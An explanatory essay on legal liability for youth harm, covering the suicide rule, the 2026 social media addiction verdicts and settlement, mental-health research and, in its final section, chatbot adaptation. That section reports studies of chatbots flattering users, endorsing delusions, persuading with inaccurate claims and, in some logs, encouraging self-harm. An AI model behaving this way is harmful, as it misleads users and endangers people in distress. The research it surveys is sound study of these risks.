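Suicide used to be a nearly complete defence for anyone sued over a death, even someone who had owed the person who died a duty of care. *The Causes of Minor Suicide* (Toomey, 2023) traces this "suicide rule" to a time when the law regarded suicide as a crime committed only by the person who died. In 1881 the US Supreme Court held that a railway was not liable for the suicide of an injured passenger. As late as 1994 an Ohio court dismissed a claim over the suicide of a teenager whom an adult had abused, because it considered suicide an unforeseeable result of abuse. The same year, a Wyoming court let a similar claim proceed on the theory that years of sexual abuse could have made the death involuntary.

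Some courts now apply a different test, set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under it, defendants are liable for the kinds of harm that made their conduct careless. The main risk of running a railway carelessly is a crash, so the railway may not be liable for a passenger's later suicide. But suicide is one of the chief risks of treating depression badly, so it makes little sense for a patient's suicide to excuse the doctor. Toomey cites a 1997 Connecticut case in which a doctor was liable for the suicide of a patient he had treated with antidepressants.

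The old rule is still the usual starting point, and the newer approach doesn't help a family if nobody could have foreseen the death. In 2013 an Arizona court rejected a father's claim that carelessness in his 14-year-old son's other home had contributed to the boy's suicide. The boy had shown no notable signs of depression, so the court never decided whether the adults had been careless. Toomey wants courts to treat a child's suicide as foreseeable whenever a parent's abuse, neglect or negligence meets certain thresholds. That would stop parents from benefiting from their failure to notice a child's distress, but it could make some parents liable for deaths they had no real way to predict.

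### The facts that changed the result

The table compares the main cases, including three claims or charges that failed.

| Case | Knew and spoke to the individual | Urged the person on in real time | Intended the harmful act | Relationship of care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weirum* | No | Yes | No | No | Liable |
| *Braun* | No | No | No | No | Liable |
| *Eimann* | No | No | No | No | Not liable |
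| *Rice* | No | No | Yes | No | Sent for trial |
| *Carter* | Yes | Yes | Recklessness was enough | No | Guilty |
| *Melchert-Dinkel*, British man | Yes | Not decisive | Yes | No | Guilty |
| *Melchert-Dinkel*, Canadian woman | Yes | Not decisive | Not enough | No | Conviction overturned |
| *Tarasoff* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Claim allowed |
| *Nally* | Yes | No | No | Not in law | Not liable |

No single fact appears in every successful case. The radio station and the magazine lost without knowing the person who did the harm, because the danger was plain from what they broadcast or printed. *Braun* and *Eimann* look identical in the table because the only important difference between them was the wording of the advertisements. *Nally* and the overturned conviction in Minnesota show that knowing the individual was not enough to make a speaker responsible. The speakers who knew the individual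 had also talked or written to that person directly, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two facts mattered more.

In nearly all of these cases, a person had chosen the words or knew the person at risk. Paladin admitted it meant to help murderers, Melchert-Dinkel's crime required intent, and Carter pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The radio station and the magazine intended no harm, but jurors could still consider what a reasonable person in the same job would have noticed. The disc jockey had seen the cars behind him, and the advertising manager had spoken to the mercenary several times before she ran his advertisement.

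## Personalised social media feeds before juries

Software chooses which video a particular teenager sees next on Instagram or YouTube, based largely on what the teenager has watched, liked and skipped. A family suing over the result therefore can't point to an employee who saw the danger and carried on. Even so, in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent. Five months later Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed to pay most American states up to $17.1 billion.

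### How a feed adapts to its user

A ranked feed starts with a pool of posts that could appear. For each post, the software estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or watch it to the end. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later estimates.

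When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a girl has a 10 per cent chance of liking a football clip and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the clip scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.185. If she has a 4 per cent chance of liking an angry post about her school and a 3 per cent chance of replying, that post scores 0.425 and appears first, although she is less likely to like it. For a classmate who never replies to angry posts, the football clip would appear first.

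If a lonely teenager watches videos about loneliness to the end, the software will score similar videos higher for that teenager. It doesn't need information about why someone lingers on a post, and nobody at the company has to know or intend the result.

The other features in the lawsuits adapt much less to each user. Endless scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, so the feed has no stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user prevents it. Both work in much the same way for everyone. Notifications prompt people to return to the app, and a company can time them to suit each person's habits.

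There is good evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform for longer. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen adult users of Facebook and Instagram a newest-first feed for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms than users who kept the ranked feed. But the experiment was about politics, so it doesn't show whether the extra time harmed anyone.

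### Why the lawsuits attacked features and not posts

Because of Section 230, a family who sued over the videos a child had watched would usually lose at once. So their lawyers needed a complaint that did not depend on the content of any post.

*Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision, gave later plaintiffs a model. Shortly before three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin in 2017, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and the parents said that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users posted. The court did not decide whether Snap was liable.

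The speed filter in *Lemmon* is easy to separate from other people's posts, but a feed consists of those posts. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had dismissed the Netflix suit the year before, had to apply *Lemmon* to hundreds of federal suits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. She considered the alleged defects one at a time instead of treating the platforms as a single product.

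| Alleged defect | Result of the 2023 ruling |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Claim goes ahead |
| No tool for users to limit their own time | Claim goes ahead |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Claim goes ahead |
| No default limit on the length of sessions | Barred by Section 230 |
| No block on use at night or in school hours | Barred by Section 230 |
| A feed with no end | Barred by Section 230 |
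| Algorithms that promote addictive use | Barred by Section 230 |
| Timing of notifications about other people's posts | Barred by Section 230 |
| Timing of notifications about the platform's own content | Barred by the First Amendment |

The test was roughly whether the company could fix the defect without publishing fewer of its users' posts or publishing them differently. Improving age checks would meet this test, but giving the feed an end would not. The most adaptive feature, the recommendation algorithm, therefore got the most protection. In 2024 the judge partly reopened the question by letting the states argue that Meta should have warned users about the risk of addiction from any of its features.

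In a parallel group of cases in the California state courts, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 but allowed the negligence claims. She read Section 230 more narrowly and let claimants argue that features such as endless scroll caused harm regardless of what the posts were about. The first case to reach a jury came from her court.

### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

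Some claimants took the opposite approach and argued that a recommendation is the platform's own speech. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge shown in a video on her "For You" page, the app's personalised feed. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed part of her mother's claim to continue. It held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 covers only information from someone else. The judges added that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

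They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to carry and promote. The majority explicitly did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett also suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

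The Third Circuit's argument is weaker than it looks. Section 230 was written for publishers of other people's work, and choosing and arranging that work is part of publishing it. *Moody* also did not rule on the kind of algorithm that TikTok was accused of using. The Ninth Circuit took a broader view of the statute in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (April 2026), in which Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed Facebook in a way that encouraged posts inciting violence against them in Myanmar. The judges held that Section 230 barred the claim.

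Platforms want both free speech protection and immunity for other people's posts, but the argument for one weakens the argument for the other. The more a feed reflects the company's judgement about what is worth seeing, the stronger its free speech defence and the easier it is to call the recommendations the company's own words. A feed that responds only to the user's behaviour looks more like a neutral carrier of other people's posts, but after *Moody* it may not count as anyone's expression.

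### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, but both settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

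Meta argued that the plaintiff's difficulties came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was more like television than social media, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

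In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found in an experiment that American adults used their phones considerably less when they could set limits on their own future use. People who were happy with their habits would have had no reason to set limits. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use. So continued use is poor evidence that people are content, though wanting to use an app less is very different from being ill.

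The jury had to answer seven questions about each company. Judging by the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), the first two were whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five were about warnings. Jurors had to decide whether YouTube knew or should have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors, whether it knew or should have known that users would not realise this, whether it failed to give an adequate warning, whether a reasonable company would have given one, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm. They answered yes to all seven questions.

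The jury had to decide whether the companies knew or should have known about the danger, but some reports of the verdict said simply that they knew.

The jury returned its verdict on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and ten consistently did. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. They then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million.

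The 70 per cent is a share of the responsibility divided between the two companies, not the share of her illness that Instagram caused. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* listed only those companies and required their percentages to add up to 100, so the jury could not assign any of the responsibility to her home life.

Like the players who sued over addictive games, K.G.M. sued over harm to herself, and the alleged chain of causation did not run through another person's crime or a suicide. California's substantial factor test also helped her. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. She still had to show that such a contribution was more likely than not, but she did not have to show that social media was the main cause of her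 illness or separate its effect from that of everything else in her childhood.

On 9 June Judge Kuhl refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She said that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). She found substantial evidence that K.G.M. was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any content", as quoted in OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026). She rejected the First Amendment defence and upheld the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026).

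An appeal court may find the phrase "regardless of any content" hard to accept, because an endless feed would hook nobody if its posts were dull. The tech writer Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. But if Instagram had replaced every post K.G.M. saw with others she liked equally well, she could still have complained that the feed never ended. That answer works well for endless scroll and autoplay, which operate in the same way whatever comes next, but less well for the recommendation algorithm, which chooses between posts.

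Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Law professor Eric Goldman said in the ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that the verdicts could be "wiped away entirely".

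### New Mexico, the Ninth Circuit and the settlement

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general had sued in 2023 after an undercover investigation into child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The money was a penalty for breaking consumer protection law, so the state did not have to prove that a feature had made a particular child ill. The verdict is therefore much weaker evidence about feeds and mental health than its size suggests. On 7 August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a youth mental health fund, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026).

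Meta had meanwhile asked the Ninth Circuit to stop some of the federal cases before trial. The court declined on 10 August in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Defendants normally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal. Immunity from suit is an exception because it is a right not to face a trial, and holding the trial would destroy that right. The judges held that Section 230 gives a company only a defence to liability, which an appeal court can still enforce after a trial. They dismissed the appeals, so about 2,400 federal suits could continue, but they did not decide which features the statute protects.

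Eight days later, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began their trial against Meta in Oakland. It was due to last until October, but Meta settled on 26 August. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes an agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The larger sum is payable over ten years. The average yearly payment would be about 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, so the changes to the apps may matter more than the money.

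The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18. Meta will limit them to two hours a day by default and block access between midnight and 6 am. Only a parent can lift either limit. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will drop to one hour and the block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta will also silence notifications at night and during school, hide like counts, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must check ages more thoroughly and pay for an independent auditor.

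In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred the claims about default time limits and night-time blocks. In 2026 she signed a judgment that imposes both, because Meta had agreed to them in a settlement. The settlement does much less about adaptation. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised, but the personalised feed will remain the default.

Meta argues that the limits will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, since teenagers who reach the limit on one app move to another. This argument serves Meta's commercial interests, but it is probably right. If teenagers do switch, researchers could learn little about the effect of using social media less from a fall in time spent on Instagram.

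The settlement also means no appeal court will review the states' case. The parties in the first federal test trial, due in June, had already settled days before it was to begin, according to Hollingsworth LLP (2026). Individuals and school districts can still sue, and Stanciuc reports that the first school district trials are due in February 2027.

### What the research on social media and mental health shows

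The jury considered one young woman's case, whereas researchers have mostly studied social media's average effects on people and found them small or hard to distinguish from zero.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that paid people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The group's wellbeing improved by 0.09 of a standard deviation compared with that of people who kept using it. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues reported two much larger experiments, conducted with about 35,000 people before the 2020 US election. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 of a standard deviation, and six weeks off Instagram improved it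 by 0.041. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, but that was an exploratory finding.

Christopher Ferguson, a leading sceptic about violent games, pooled 27 experiments on social media in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.088, which was not statistically significant. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch objected that he had combined very short breaks from social media, when people may feel worse because they miss their phones, with longer ones. When they separated the studies by length of break, the longer breaks did show a benefit. The objection is sensible, but regrouping studies after seeing the results makes it easier for researchers to find what they expect.

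These experiments have two weaknesses, which bias the results in opposite directions. Participants know whether they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Someone who quits alone may also lose touch with friends who are still online, which would hide some of the benefit of everybody quitting together. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn and colleagues, found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own, but would pay $28 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included.

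A study of Facebook's early years comes closer to measuring the effect on a whole community. Facebook opened to American colleges in groups, starting in 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' mental health before and after Facebook reached each college, and reported that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 of a standard deviation. Facebook had no news feed for most of that period. If the estimate is right, a social network can do some harm without adapting to its users, perhaps because students compare themselves with one another.

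Nearly all of this evidence concerns adults or college students. Researchers study younger people mostly by following them over time. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years. Higher symptoms did not predict more use later. By contrast, Heffer and colleagues found in 2019 that social media use among Canadian teenagers did not predict later depression, but depressed girls went on to use social media more. Comparing children with themselves, as Nagata and colleagues did, removes the effect of stable differences between families, but a change in a child's life, such as losing a friend, could still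 lead to both loneliness and scrolling.

Heavy users show larger differences. Riehm and colleagues followed 6,595 American adolescents and reported in 2019 that those who used social media for more than six hours a day had about 1.78 times non-users' risk of anxiety and depressive symptoms, after adjusting for earlier problems. If the whole difference were causal, social media would account for 0.78/1.78, or 44 per cent, of such cases among the heaviest users. That is close to the 50 per cent a claimant relying only on averages would need, but much of the difference could be due to self-selection.

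In a 2024 report, a committee of the US National Academies did not find enough support to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. It also did not conclude that social media is safe for every adolescent, and an average effect near zero is weak evidence that it is. Suppose that leaving Instagram improved the mental health of 5 per cent of users by one standard deviation and did nothing for the rest. The average improvement would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the experiment on Instagram found. The average would be the same if 15 per cent improved by one standard deviation and 10 per cent got worse by the same amount.

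Beyens and colleagues looked for such differences in a 2020 paper, *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. They asked 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day how they felt and whether they had been browsing social media. About 46 per cent tended to feel better after browsing, 44 per cent felt no different and 10 per cent felt worse. The sample was small and the effects were momentary, but the study measured differences between individuals that are lost in an average. It can't show whether the feeds made the teenagers respond differently, because the researchers didn't record what each of them saw.

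### Whether this is another moral panic

Masnick thinks much of the alarm is a moral panic. He relies on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University who has worked with suicidal teenagers in hospital. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but the wrong word for the vast majority. Psychologists have no agreed test for social media addiction. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, made a related criticism of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that researchers had searched for the large effects Haidt described and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results, and that troubled teenagers may simply use social media more.

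Haidt argues that the comparison with comic books fails because teenagers' mental health got worse in several countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones spread, and no rival explanation fits so many countries at once. The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in those years, and the measured effects look too small to explain the whole decline. His stronger argument is that experiments on individuals can't capture what happens when a whole school moves its social life online.

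The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. That is compatible with the National Academies' finding that nobody had shown widespread harm. Parents and regulators may reasonably want evidence of safety first, particularly as Orben's cycle suggests that proof of harm tends to come too late to be useful.

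The claim that social media has addicted a generation goes far enough beyond the evidence to count as a moral panic, unlike the narrower claim that certain features seriously harm a minority of heavy users. Nesi argues that keeping to the narrower claim strengthens the case for holding platforms responsible. The narrower claim is also closer to what K.G.M. had to prove.

### What the verdict shows about causation

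If Instagram's design harmed K.G.M., then it can harm someone, so in that sense a finding of specific causation includes one of general causation. But the general conclusion is only as reliable as the specific finding. Ten jurors thought it more likely than not that the design had harmed K.G.M., and two disagreed. They were judging one childhood and could not observe how it would have gone without a phone. In a case about a chemical, judges usually want population studies showing that the chemical can cause the disease before they consider whether it caused the claimant's. The K.G.M. verdict form had no separate question about whether the design can cause such harm in general.

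The verdict also does not show how common such harm is. Suppose 20 million young Americans use a platform. If its design seriously harms 1 in 20,000 of them, there are 1,000 potential plaintiffs with a true story, and if it harms 1 in 20, there are a million. A jury that hears from one of them learns almost nothing about which rate is right, and thousands of lawsuits could arise at either rate.

Later juries don't have to follow this one, and each claimant will have to prove her own harm. The appeal may also leave open whether Instagram made K.G.M. ill, because Meta will win either way if the judges decide that Section 230 protects endless scroll.

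## What chatbots that adapt to their users do to them

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, whereas a social media feed selects from posts other people have written. Two people who type the same question can get different answers because of what they said earlier. Researchers have run good experiments on how this affects people's opinions and how they see their own quarrels. The evidence about psychosis and suicide is much weaker and consists mostly of individual cases.

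### Three kinds of adaptation

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model's input includes the conversation so far, so anything a user typed earlier can affect the next reply. If someone writes early on that their sister betrayed them, later replies will tend to be written as if she did.

Memory extends this to later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how software extracts short notes from a conversation, finds the relevant ones when the same user returns, and adds them to the model's input. The model stays the same, but a user who mentioned a divorce in March may get replies that allude to it in June.

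The third kind of adaptation happens in training. People compare pairs of replies, the developer trains a scoring program to predict which reply people will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This adapts the model to its users as a group, so it affects even first-time users.

Training on people's preferences can make a chatbot sycophantic, or prone to agreeing with and flattering its user, even if nobody intends it. Suppose people slightly prefer flattery, choosing the more flattering of two replies 55 per cent of the time. In the usual formula, the difference between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. One common training method, taken to its theoretical optimum, multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. If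 β is 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold. A model that flattered people half the time before training would then do so 88 per cent of the time.

Context and memory can make chatbots more sycophantic. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models replied with and without those conversations as context. Giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user increased its excessive agreement by 45 per cent. But some models also became more sycophantic when given artificial text unrelated to the user, so not all of the increase comes from knowing the person.

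### Advice that takes the user's side

On one Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote. In 51 per cent of cases, on average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a version that endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, or to one that endorsed them less often. Afterwards, on a seven-point scale, people who had used the first, more sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.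 Yet they rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic.

The experiment measured people's stated intentions minutes after the conversation, not whether they apologised. It also had no control group that skipped the conversation, so some of the difference may have arisen because the non-sycophantic chatbot made people doubt themselves. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some reason to think so. In that study, chatbots told to weaken people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but chatbots told to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. Politics may differ from a family quarrel, where people often want to be told they were right. Either way, a user of a sycophantic chatbot doesn't hear the doubts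 that a franker adviser would have raised.

### Whether knowing the user makes a chatbot more persuasive

Researchers can isolate the effect of personal information only by comparing a chatbot that has it with the same chatbot without it. In 2025 Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, sex and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.

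This result compares a chatbot with humans, so it doesn't prove that personalisation works, though people often cite it as proof. Without the details, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the details made the difference, because one result can be significant and another not, even when the two are similar.

More direct comparisons have mostly found that personalisation adds little to persuasion. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader converse with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different sort of person from the reader consistently did worse than generic ones, so a chatbot that misjudges its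 user may be less persuasive than one that doesn't adapt. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies have found little advantage in targeting individuals over a strong generic prompt.

Chatbots can be very persuasive without personal details about their users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, the chatbots moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. People given a £1 bonus also donated an average of 15 pence more of it to charity after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a canvasser.

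The chatbots' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limited version could still respond to whatever the user said, so responsiveness alone gave it no advantage, although shorter replies also left less room for tailoring. Some of the same researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models showed only small gains from personalisation.

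The number of factual claims predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) similarly found that chatbots could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

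When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the chatbots' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In these experiments, people sat through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

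This is reassuring about elections, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. The same result is less reassuring about users in distress. The covert version probably had few chances to argue, because most people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. A lonely or suicidal user, however, may return to the same painful subject every night, and a sycophantic chatbot would reinforce that user's view instead of opposing it.

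### Trials of companions and therapists

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to personal or impersonal topics. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the results could not show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

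*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika for ten minutes a day for three weeks or, as a control group, to play word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on its users' social lives or relationships. With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 of a standard deviation or more, which is over four times the benefit that American adults got from leaving Facebook for a month. The heaviest users also spend far more than ten minutes a day with chatbots.

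Chatbots designed for therapy have produced more encouraging results. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a 210-person randomised trial of a generative chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressed users' scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by about 6 points, compared with fewer than 3 for depressed people on a waiting list.

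People on a waiting list know that they are getting no treatment, which can make any treatment look better. The chatbot was also built for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations, so the results don't show how a general chatbot affects someone who uses it alone. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard wants trials as rigorous as those for other treatments and says he is "not impressed" by the trials so far, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

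Older trials are even less relevant to today's products. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* counts rule-based programs, which follow a decision tree, as chatbots. These programs interact with users but don't adapt to them. Clinicians could read every reply in advance, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure quoted in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). With more than 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

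These figures count people who seem to be in distress, whatever the cause, so they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. They also depend on software to recognise distress. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, then 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. It will also miss people because, as Moore and colleagues point out, users may refer to suicide in euphemisms.

Psychiatrists have proposed a way that chatbots could worsen delusions. *The Parallel Consultation* describes an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot matches a user's language, tailors its replies and agrees with them, so that together they elaborate a belief that a friend would have questioned. The existing case reports cannot establish that this spiral makes anyone psychotic.

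*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Of the reports, 102 described delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the belief. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide. The group had asked specifically for accounts of harm, so the sample can't show how common harm is.

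Most people who gave a date said the trouble began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing fits the idea that adaptation did harm, but more people were also using chatbots by then. The survey also opened that August, and people are more likely to report recent events.

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages exchanged between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. This category includes summarising what the user has just said, which therapists also do, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. More worryingly, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots'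 messages attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas.

In these logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10 per cent, or about seven. Because all 19 people had come to harm, these logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots respond this way to users in general.

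*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody can tell what they counted as encouragement without seeing the conversations.

Hospital records cover many more people. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre for mentions of AI. They found 28 people (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot appeared to amplify existing symptoms in most cases, and to set off new ones in someone previously well in only three. Østergaard's team found 38 patients with apparent harm of various kinds among nearly 54,000 in Denmark (0.07 per cent). They also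 found patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

Both percentages are probably too low, because they include only cases in which a clinician asked or heard about chatbots and wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, but theirs is the share of psychiatric patients harmed over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show symptoms in a given week.

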